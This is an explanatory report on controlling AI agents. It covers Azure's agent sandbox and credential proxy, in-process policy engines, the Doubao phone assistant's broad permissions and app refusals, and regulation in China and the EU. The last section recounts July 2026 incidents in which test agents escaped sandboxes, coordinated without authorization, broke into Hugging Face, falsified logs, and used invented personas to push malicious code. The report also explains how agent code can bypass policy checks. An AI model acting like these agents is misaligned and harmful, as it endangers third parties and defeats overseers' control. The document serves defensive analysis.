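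In the new design, the software that runs the agent's reasoning loop and controls its permissions stays in a trusted runtime. Generated code and tools run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent has full control inside this machine, but its only connection to the runtime is a narrow interface. Outgoing network connections are blocked unless a rule outside the machine allows them. The agent could still try to send a screenshot to the text-recognition service, but the request would fail.

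Tools still need to log in to GitHub, Azure and other services. According to Mehta and Agarwal, the microVM never holds the real credentials for this. When a tool asks for one, it receives a stand-in that has no value elsewhere. Suppose the agent wants to upload a code change:

1. The upload tool requests a credential in the usual way and receives the stand-in.
2. The tool sends its request, with the stand-in, through a proxy outside the microVM.
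3. The proxy checks that the stand-in belongs to this tool call, this code repository and this operation, and that nothing has used it before.
4. If the checks succeed, the proxy replaces the stand-in with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

The stand-in is much like a capability token for a single payment to the railway. An agent that copied the stand-in could not use it for another repository, or again for the same one.

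Microsoft's documentation is less clear on this point. Its *Security overview* describes credential theft as "structurally impossible". In one passage, the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. In another, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, which runs inside the microVM. Only the first version matches Mehta and Agarwal's rule. In the second, other code in the process might be able to read the token while it is valid.

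Even protecting credentials perfectly would not have prevented the third failure, because a legitimate request can return a secret as ordinary data. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tools' results before the model reads them, but it can only remove secrets it recognizes.

### Who approves a change in Azure

The agent that shut down the virtual machine had permission to do so, and it used a route that the approval policy did not cover, so mediation was incomplete. Mehta and Agarwal write that the current rule for production systems lets the agent read without asking, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions.

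In an example from Microsoft's *User roles*, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration problem, and the agent drafts a plan. An administrator approves it, and the agent makes the change using its managed identity, which is its own account in Azure. If that account lacks the necessary permission, the agent can ask to use the approving user's credentials for the operation. Azure does not keep these credentials afterwards.

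Customers can also choose an Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes without waiting for approval, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*. This conflicts with Mehta and Agarwal's statement that every change needs a person, unless they meant only Microsoft's own use of the agent. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, deletions are blocked in either mode, and the agent must respect locks that customers place on resources.

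Even in Review mode, the buttons to approve or deny an action appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, without this approval unless the customer adds a separate control. Such messages could reveal confidential data, so the approval buttons may protect users less than they expect.

Mehta and Agarwal want to replace blanket approval with a guard, separate from the agent's reasoning, that scores the risk of each action. The score would depend on the operation, its target and whether the evidence for the action is current. The agent might restart a test machine automatically, but it would need a person's approval to shut down an important server based on old evidence. They describe this as the least settled part of the design.

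A simpler rule could have prevented the shutdown. A program outside the agent could record the results of the five checks and block the shutdown until all five had succeeded. This rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense. The guard would be more useful where nobody can write the necessary checks in advance.

The agent also serves many people, so it could become a confused deputy. Someone with few privileges could teach it a habit that it later follows while working for an administrator. In the new design, the caller's role determines which tools, credentials and memories are available before the model starts to reason. The context may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it.

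Mehta and Agarwal draw on a year of production use, but they report no attack success rates, no counts of blocked actions and no comparison between the old and new designs. They disclose two more gaps, which they have since closed. The agent could carry out a blocked action through another channel that avoided the checks, and a connected tool could expand what it did after Microsoft had accepted it. The article is good evidence of how these systems fail, but much weaker evidence of how often the new design will fail.

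### A policy check in the agent's own process

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April. Its policy engine intercepts an agent's actions before they run and checks them against written rules. Microsoft calls it "the kernel for AI agents". But the toolkit usually runs as a library in the same process as the agent, and *AgentKernel* quotes the project's description of it as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

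Microsoft explains the need for the toolkit with the example of an agent that tries to delete records from a user database. If the policy allows the agent to read the database but not to delete anything, the policy engine refuses the call when the agent sends a deletion command through its database tool.

Now suppose the agent also has a tool that runs Python code in the same process. That code may be able to replace the engine's checking function with one that always returns "allow". It might also find the database password in the process's memory and open its own connection. Then the engine would still work correctly, but it would never receive the deletion command. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to do this. The Azure agent reconstructed a login only to finish its task after its token had expired.

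The danger depends on whether the agent can run code. If the surrounding program uses the model's output only to choose among a few fixed tools, the model cannot directly change the policy engine. A check in the same process may then be adequate, provided the tools have no flaw that lets text run as code. This does not hold for a coding agent, or one that loads other people's plugins, because it runs code that could change the policy engine.

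Moving the check elsewhere helps by different amounts:

| Where the check runs | Can the agent's code change it? | Can the agent's code avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Often | Yes, with any credential in the process |
| In another process under the same account | Sometimes, for example by editing a policy file | Yes, with any credential the account can read |
| Under another account | Only through a flaw or a bad setting | Yes, with any access the agent's account still has |
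| Outside a virtual machine, with the credentials | Only through a flaw or a bad setting | Only by a route the check does not cover |

A separate process is therefore not enough if the agent keeps the database password. As with the adapters in *AgentKernel*, the check has to control the only way in, which the Azure proxy is meant to do.

Developers have practical reasons to keep the check in the agent's process. Microsoft shows how to add the toolkit to an existing .NET agent in a few lines, without changing its tools or how agents coordinate. A separate proxy would require developers to run another service and change how every tool logs in. A library also receives the tool's name and arguments directly, while a check at the network boundary may have to reconstruct them from the traffic.

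Speed is a weaker reason. Microsoft reports that 99% of the toolkit's checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. In UFO², each call to the language model took about 10 seconds, or 100,000 times as long. A check in another process could take a hundred times as long as the toolkit's and still be hardly noticeable.

The project has more than 9,500 tests, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. These tests can show that the engine applies its rules correctly, but not that an agent's code has no way around the engine. Another weakness is that rules for agents tend to be scattered across prompts, frameworks and application code. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a newer module that addresses this by giving developers a common way to state when the agent's program should consult a policy and how it should enforce the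 answer. This makes the rules easier to find and review, but an agent that can alter the program enforcing them can still avoid them.

The toolkit's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, according to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent summary. These containers protect the rest of the computer from an agent, but they don't protect the policy engine if it runs in the same process as the agent. Help Net Security describes a way to run the toolkit on Azure as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's, which keeps the engine out of the agent's process.

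## Who may be the system agent: the Doubao phone

On Windows, Microsoft makes the operating system, the rules for agents and some of the agents, so it can decide who holds which authority. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did not have that control when it released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on December 1, 2025. The assistant ran on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE, and operated apps owned by ByteDance's competitors. It could book tickets, compare prices and place orders across apps, but only because ZTE had authorized it, according to Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025). ByteDance had not asked the apps' owners for permission, and within days several of the largest apps had stopped working with the assistant.

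### Permissions that bypass the sandbox

Android runs each app in its own sandbox, so a rail app can't open a banking app's files, read its memory or press its buttons. But all apps share one screen and one touch sensor, which the operating system normally manages. ZTE gave the assistant access to both.

Zou and colleagues list the permissions of the assistant's three components. One of them is called "AI Kernel", although it is not a governing kernel. It can draw over other apps and read shared storage. A second component can record sound and list the installed apps. The third, AutoAction, carries out the user's tasks and has the most powerful permissions:

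| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `READ_FRAME_BUFFER` | Reading the finished image of the screen, whichever app drew it |
| `CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT` | Capturing content that an app has marked as protected |
| `INJECT_EVENTS` | Sending taps and typing that apps receive as if they came from the user |
| `REORDER_TASKS`, `REMOVE_TASKS`, `REAL_GET_TASKS` | Seeing which apps are running, switching between them and closing them |

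AutoAction also uses hidden Android functions to run apps on virtual displays, which the user doesn't see, so the assistant can order a meal in one app while the user reads the news in another.

With these permissions, the assistant can read the balance once the banking app has drawn it on the screen, and press "Pay" as the user would, without breaking into the app's sandbox. The app's own checks don't stop this, because the user is logged in. ByteDance could not have obtained this access alone. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) explains that `INJECT_EVENTS` is a system-level permission that depended on the partnership with ZTE, and that no rule prevents other manufacturers from granting it too.

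Zou and colleagues call this set of permissions "God Mode" and warn that anyone who compromised the assistant could take over the whole phone. In their tests, the assistant could not take screenshots of pages that apps had marked as protected, and it refused to transfer money or delete emails. But it opened a counterfeit copy of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and followed a link in a phishing email. When asked to forward a recent message, it sent a contact a verification code without warning. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

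### Why the apps shut it out

*WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that by December 4, users who ran WeChat through the assistant were seeing a message about an abnormal login environment and losing their connection. Two large banking apps also blocked the assistant. The restrictions soon spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings, according to Caixin (2025).

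Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking any specific action and suggested that the assistant had triggered existing security controls. This is plausible because, as Zou and colleagues point out, an agent can't prove its identity to an app, and the app can't distinguish an agent's taps from a person's. Defenses against malware therefore treat agents and malicious automation alike, so an app's owner has to weaken those defenses or block every agent. Sacks reports that the banks had the same difficulty and saw it as an opening for fraud.

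The apps' owners also had commercial reasons. Many apps earn money from advertisements and recommendations, which an assistant can skip when making a purchase. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Sacks finds no consensus in China about whether security or commercial power matters more in the dispute.

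Users also worried about their data. In a widely shared video, the owner of a Doubao phone found that a bank balance was visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step of a planned task, but that the images are not stored on the server or used for training. Sacks still considers it unclear which data leaves the phone and when.

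On December 5, ByteDance announced that it would limit the assistant in certain situations, while defending users' right to use AI (China Daily, 2025). The limits covered finance, gaming and the collection of rewards (Singapore Polytechnic, *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*, 2025). Some media reported that regulators had summoned the company's executives, but a person familiar with the matter denied this (TechNode, 2025).

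### From automatic access to a list of refusals

The first phones nevertheless remained useful. Most frequently used apps came to work with the assistant, according to 闫 (2026) in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, published in the magazine *China Entrepreneur*. Then, on September 14, 2026, owners found that the assistant could no longer hail taxis or order takeaways for them. This time ByteDance had imposed the restriction itself, and the same day it released a consumer version of the assistant with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP).

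SAEP lets developers refuse automation throughout an app or only for certain pages and actions. 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议* lists screenshots, simulated input, deletions and the final step of publishing a post among the things they can forbid. For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. When the second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale on September 16, a reporter for 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) could not get the assistant to post, shop or order food in WeChat, Taobao and two other popular apps, but it worked in ByteDance's apps.

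After the 30 days, developers who have not objected are treated as consenting, and the assistant gradually gains access to their apps, depending on how risky the apps are. 闫 compares this with robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website search engines should leave alone, but SAEP is meant to be harder to ignore. A policy module combines the agent's identity, the phone's security rules, the app's declaration and the user's authorization into one decision. The system enforces that decision where the agent would read the screen or send a tap, and records the result. This is the work of a governing kernel. ByteDance wrote the protocol and also makes the agent.

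When the 30 days ended on October 14, the owners of 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* (杨, 2026) gives the number as 155. Of the 151, Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 65, Alibaba for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and the delivery company Meituan for 11. The other 38 included two large banks and the three national telephone companies. ByteDance updates the list weekly, and developers who have not responded can still refuse.

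The list doesn't include reasons. A bank has obvious reasons to be cautious, but the list also includes AI apps that compete with Doubao, such as DeepSeek, Kimi, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concludes that the question is now whether apps will let a model operate a phone, rather than whether the model can, and answers "mostly not yet".

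A refusal is supposed to leave the user free to operate the app by hand. But on September 24, owners of the NaviX Ultra reported that Honor of Kings warned them about their device and logged them out. The Doubao team replied that the assistant had not interacted with Tencent's games. Nobody has confirmed the cause. If Tencent's controls reacted to the phone itself, owners lost access to the game because of an assistant they weren't using.

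### Should an app be able to refuse a user's agent?

Three parties claim authority over an agent's action on a phone. The user owns the account and gave the instruction. The app's owner runs the service and may bear the losses if something goes wrong. The platform, meaning the companies that make the operating system and the device, decides which programs can read the screen or send a tap. In December 2025, ByteDance relied on permission from the user and the platform. The dispute is over whether the app's owner must also agree, a requirement Chinese lawyers call dual authorization.

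The case for it is strongest when the user's mistake would harm someone else. A bank that cannot tell a customer from an agent has more trouble detecting fraud. A group chat contains messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them, and the phone's owner can't agree on their behalf. Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted by Singapore Management University, was surprised that ZTE had granted such deep access without the developers' consent. He asked who would be accountable for errors when an agent acts without the user's explicit approval.

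The opposing case starts from the idea that the agent is only the user's instrument. 闫 quotes five Chinese legal scholars who all hold that the user's authorization should be enough. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University argues that an agent assists the user or acts in the user's place, so the legal effects of its actions belong to the user whatever technique it uses. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law argues from data protection law that users may already transfer their data between apps, so a platform should not be able to use its own permission as a barrier. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University adds that dual authorization would restrict everyday use and make agents much more expensive to develop.

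These arguments don't cover cases where the agent has been misled. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University argues that the user bears the consequences, provided that the agent carried out the instruction accurately. A successful prompt injection breaks that condition, and the app can't detect that this has happened. The right to transfer data also doesn't clearly include a right to act. Exporting a list of past orders is different from placing a new order, which commits the seller as well as the buyer.

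But the security argument justifies a much narrower veto than many apps have used. It supports refusing transfers, or asking the customer to confirm them. It is less clear why an agent that only compares prices in a shopping app should need the shop's approval. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University suggests a standard under which the assistant would stop at a high-risk action and return control to the user. Verifiable identities for agents, such as Aura's, would further weaken the case for a veto, because an app that could recognize an agent could limit what it does. A company could then no longer justify refusing all access by saying that it can't tell who is tapping.

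The user's agent can also favor its maker. Sacks reports that some people in China want to treat agents as digital gatekeepers under antitrust law, so that Doubao could not steer shoppers to the store on ByteDance's video app Douyin. The refusals may encourage such steering, because they leave ByteDance's apps among the few that the assistant can operate.

### What the Chinese government has said

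On May 8, 2026, three agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued implementation opinions on agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. In the translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, the opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. The definition covers both phone assistants that tap buttons and those that call structured interfaces.

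The opinions set one clear limit: an agent may not exceed the authority its user has given it. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), 虎嗅's commentary on the government's recent documents, says they also encourage work on registration platforms, digital identities, declarations of what an agent can do, compliant payments and controls on behavior. Much of this resembles the infrastructure that Aura needs, but it is a development program rather than a finished set of duties.

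The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* followed in September. According to the 虎嗅 commentary, it treats the risks of agents separately and covers them from design and deployment through planning, tool use and memory to the agent's retirement. The framework therefore extends the government's attention from what a model writes to what an agent can do.

The limit in the May opinions would forbid an assistant from buying two tickets when its user asked for one. It doesn't require WeChat to admit the assistant, because limiting the agent's authority creates no duty for anyone else. The commentary makes the same point about booking a flight. The user's consent is only the first permission the assistant needs, and the airline, the payment company, the bank and the phone's operating system may each require their own. For now, the companies are settling the question of access themselves through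 refusals and SAEP.

### What the European Commission ordered Google to do

The European Union addressed the problem by regulating platforms. Article 6(7) of its Digital Markets Act requires companies designated as gatekeepers, including Google, to give rivals the same access to operating system features as the gatekeepers' own services have. Bruegel (2026), a research institute in Brussels, notes that the Commission is now applying this rule to AI services on Android for the first time.

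The European Commission opened its proceedings on January 27, 2026, and adopted a binding decision on July 16. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 features that Google must share free of charge, including waking an assistant by voice, reading the context on the screen and running in the background. Another is screen automation, in which an assistant operates another app in a separate virtual window by imitating the user. This is close to what AutoAction did on the Doubao phone. On Android, Google had reserved screen automation for its own services, such as the Gemini assistant.

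The Commission describes two ways for an assistant to act in other apps, with different kinds of consent. With structured integration, an assistant may perform only tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available. For screen automation, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the app's. Neither measure settles whether an app's owner may block automation, because the decision binds Google and not the owner.

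Google may still restrict five sensitive features, including screen automation and structured integration, to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants. Google must publish its final terms and start accepting applications by May 1, 2027, and each assessment may take up to four weeks. Most of the measures are due with Android 18, and no later than August 1, 2027, so their effects on competition and security are not yet known.

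Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because the five restricted features are the ones a rival assistant needs most. Google will define the criteria, approve the outside certifiers and choose the body that hears appeals. It may also suspend a certified assistant on "a consistent body of evidence" of serious harm, without a defined standard for that evidence. One criterion is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to test than whether an interface works.

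In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from access. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission probably regards agents as a greater risk than the connected devices at issue in that case. The tests of Doubao give that view some support. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell a legitimate security check from an excuse to exclude a competitor, especially when the criteria are vague.

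Mandatory access can also delay products. The same interoperability rules are why Apple will not offer its Siri AI in the EU when iOS 27 launches, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026).

The two Doubao arrangements and the European decision divide authority differently:

| Whose consent? | Doubao preview, December 2025 | SAEP, after October 14, 2026 | EU decision on screen automation |
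|---|---|---|---|
| User | Required | Required | Required |
| App's owner | Not sought | Assumed unless the owner refuses | Not mentioned |
| Platform | ZTE granted system permissions | The phone enforces a combined policy | Google must give access but may require certification |

### The kernel as gatekeeper

The same objection applies to a governing kernel. Whoever runs its registry and writes its policy also decides which agents may compete. Many of the phone makers and operating-system vendors that would run Aura's registry sell their own assistants. They could deny a rival agent an identity card, or set its permission ceiling too low for the agent to be useful, and cite security either way.

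Anderson's requirements make this worse, because an excluded competitor cannot bypass a monitor that meets them. Aura stores the registry's public keys in the phone's start-up chain to prevent an attacker from substituting a false registry, but this would also prevent the phone's owner from adding an honest one.

Keeping rivals out does not necessarily make users safer, because a developer who cannot get proper access may turn to a route with fewer controls than a kernel would impose. One such route is accessibility services, which exist to help people with disabilities operate their phones. A Chinese research institute examined six phones whose agents used these services, which let them read private content on the screen and tap buttons. Sacks reports that some phones left the service on after the agent had hailed a taxi.

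Having several registries could reduce the power of each. Zou and colleagues allow for a federated registry but don't specify how its members would make decisions, and the rule matters. Suppose each of five registries mistakenly approves 1% of malicious agents, independently of the others. If one approval is enough, an attacker who applies to all five has about a 5% chance of getting in. If all five must approve, the attacker's chance is tiny, but any one registry can exclude a competitor. Requiring three approvals prevents any registry from admitting or excluding an agent alone, but withdrawing a dangerous agent's card in an emergency might then require three organizations to act quickly.

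Another possibility is to separate identity from permission. In September 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center launched a platform that helps agents find and authenticate one another, using the existing systems for internet names and digital certificates. According to the 虎嗅 commentary, the platform does not approve individual actions. It therefore gives its operator less power over competition than Aura's registry would. The security drawback is that a verified identity shows only who made an agent, so someone else still has to decide what the agent may do.

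Open interfaces would let any assistant request the same kernel functions on the same terms. Outsiders could then test whether Google's assistant gets a faster or fuller response than a rival's. The Commission's final decision requires specific interfaces less often than its draft did, which *Keeping the Gate* calls regrettable because a published interface is much easier to check than a promise of equal results. But each additional assistant with access to the screen gives attackers another program to manipulate, and the kernel has to mediate another path for every function added.

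Structured interfaces like Aura's expose less than screen automation does. Sacks reports that Samsung's Galaxy S26 mainly uses such interfaces, although Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads and taps the screen. Structured interfaces give app owners back their veto, because the owners have to build them. Varakantham expects they would want payment or a share of the agent's revenue.

Finally, users could choose the system agent, as they choose a browser. This would help competition most, but the system agent sees the user's requests, plans and preferences, and users can't easily judge whether it resists attack. In Aura, a hostile system agent could also request every permission within the ceiling. To make the choice reasonably safe, the kernel would have to treat even the system agent as untrusted, as in *AgentKernel*, and issue tokens only for payments and recipients that the user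 had confirmed on a screen the agent could not control. The user would then have more confirmations to read, and the agent could still see the private information it needed for planning.

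## A boundary that failed and a boundary that held: two incidents of July 2026

A kernel that treats even the system agent as untrusted is built on the assumption that agents will look for ways around the rules. In July 2026, agents did this in two cybersecurity evaluations. In OpenAI's evaluation, agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents stayed inside their virtual machines but used their internet access to target real people. Neither organization was testing a governing kernel, so the incidents are evidence about the assumptions behind such a kernel but don't show how well one works.

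### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that its public products use and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet or to other agents. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet.

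The trouble began two months before the break-in, during training. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No response |
| May 26 | Some reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access |
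| June 26–27 | They gained administrator rights over Artifactory | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Their activity made Artifactory crash | Responders rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and resumed the evaluations |
| July 8–10 | They set up a new message board, regained internet access and found exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | No response |
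| July 11–13 | They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | No response |
| July 19–20 | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster | After another alert, responders stopped the evaluation and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later, when some of the credentials they had collected turned out to be ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

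Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

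OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share used the board. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined.

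The agents also divided planning from acting on their own. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of the work. OpenAI had not authorized that agent to assign work. The others cooperated because they expected the results to help everyone and were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their tasks.

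OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. A kernel that accepts only capability tokens would have ignored the message, since the sender had no right to grant access to Hugging Face. Some other agents refused to take part, but their refusals were not binding on the other agents.

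OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree about the motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes that the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that graded them. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, locking away the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

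The same belief led some agents to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors used different records from those the researchers received. A governing kernel's audit log should therefore record the action that reached the kernel, not an account that passes through the agent's own environment.

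The researchers had only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. Their investigation stopped at July 13, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company on July 19.

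### The events of July 19

On July 19, agents escaped from a container and took over the machine it ran on. From there they gained administrator access to the cluster of computers that ran Artifactory. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also changed a live evaluation by taking control of the connections other agents used to reach it.

On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials, which let them forge new ones. *AgentKernel* acknowledges the same danger for its registry's signing key. Other agents, running a different internal model, later regained administrator rights over Artifactory with key material that earlier agents had left behind. The authority an agent acquires can therefore outlast its run if another agent can find what it left.

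The monitoring tool raised an alert before the agents read its credentials, and that alert led to the investigation. But responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, the agents had gained control of the cluster and changed the evaluation. An alert alone would be a poor substitute for mediation against agents that work this fast.

### Two assumptions that proved false

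OpenAI had assumed that agents could communicate only through approved channels. It gives some agents a tool for working together, but these agents were meant to work alone. They found one another because they all used the same Artifactory service, which was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. The permissions they needed to install software also let them leave messages. The message board began as a misuse of permitted access, before any agent had broken through a boundary.

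A kernel that checks every official message between agents, as Aura's does, could miss a board like this if it treats software installation as an unrelated, harmless action. This illustrates Schneider's warning that a rule against sending has to cover every way to send. Giving each agent its own copy of the package service would have closed this channel, though with some drawbacks. Rebuilding the shared service left it open, and agents had a new board running within three days.

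The other assumption was that the agents could not reach the machinery that governed them. Part of that machinery worked on July 9, when OpenAI's network controls blocked an internet connection attempted by an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which had the internet access that the agents lacked. The agents made Artifactory use that access for them, so it became a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

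For the claim "no agent can reach the internet", the trusted computing base therefore included Artifactory, a large commercial product with flaws that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's developer knew about. Nobody could have verified it in the way Anderson wanted. A proved operating-system kernel would not have fixed Artifactory, though it would have helped against the July 19 escape, which relied on a known flaw in the Linux kernel of the kind seL4's proof is meant to exclude.

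OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and is adding technical measures to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. These changes follow the same principle as the redesigned Azure agent, whose controls sit outside the machine that the agent can alter.

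OpenAI later tested whether its other safeguards would have helped. Its automatic reviewer, an LLM judge that checks actions needing extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor with hindsight, and the tests replayed old runs in which the agents were not trying to get past the reviewer. The agents had studied their scorer closely, and they might have studied the reviewer too if it had blocked them.

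### AISI's agents used the access they had

AISI's agents had a similar task, which was to work through a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and retrieve a flag. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

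AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out or attack those systems.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

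These actions were within the technical permissions AISI had granted but outside its intended purpose. OpenAI (2026) explains that the agents were authorized to attack only the simulated networks. The task prompt listed those networks and some off-limits systems, but it did not say how the agents could use the open internet. AISI had considered instructions on internet use unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend.

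An error in the prompt also contributed in some runs, by making the agent believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. But agents misbehaved even in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought everything was part of the test.

The figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent and the ten runs were not independent. Although the boundary around AISI's systems held, the separation between agents did not. The agent behind most of the actions left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind.

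AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and the finer controls on internet access that its other evaluations already had.

### Crossing a boundary and misusing permission

The two incidents look similar in their results but call for different defenses:

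| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct internet access | Blocked | Allowed |
| Escape from the test environment | Yes | No attempt |
| Unapproved contact between agents | Through the package service | Through public messages and files |
| Most serious outcome | A break-in at Hugging Face | A failed attempt to plant malicious code |
| Main missing control | A boundary without a way around it | A limit on what agents could do online |

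An agent crosses a boundary when it does something the system was supposed to make impossible. The remedy is to find and close the path it used, and in principle a proof or a thorough test could show that no such path remains. An agent needs no such path to misuse authority it has been given. If a kernel's policy allows an agent to use the internet, the kernel can satisfy all of Anderson's requirements and still let the agent create a false identity.

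Stricter permissions would have stopped much of what happened at AISI. The kernel could, for example, have let agents download files from a list of sites but not create accounts, post comments or upload anything. It would have to distinguish between operations as well as addresses, because GitHub, where the agent approached the maintainer, is also an obvious place to find tools. The Azure agent's proxy does this for services it knows. Doing it for the whole internet would be much harder, and banning everything else would make the test less realistic.

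If an agent does need to post online, fixed rules become less useful. A comment from an invented person looks like any other comment, and whether it is deceptive depends on facts that the kernel does not control. An LLM judge that had followed the agent's earlier actions might recognize the deception. In the incident, the effective check was the project's own rule that a person had to approve code changes.

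A third case, from the security company Irregular, fits neither category. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website, and the model mistook that site for part of the exercise and attacked it. The model had not broken through any boundary and was trying to follow its instructions. A kernel would have prevented this only if someone had configured it correctly, and seL4's security proofs also assume correct configuration.

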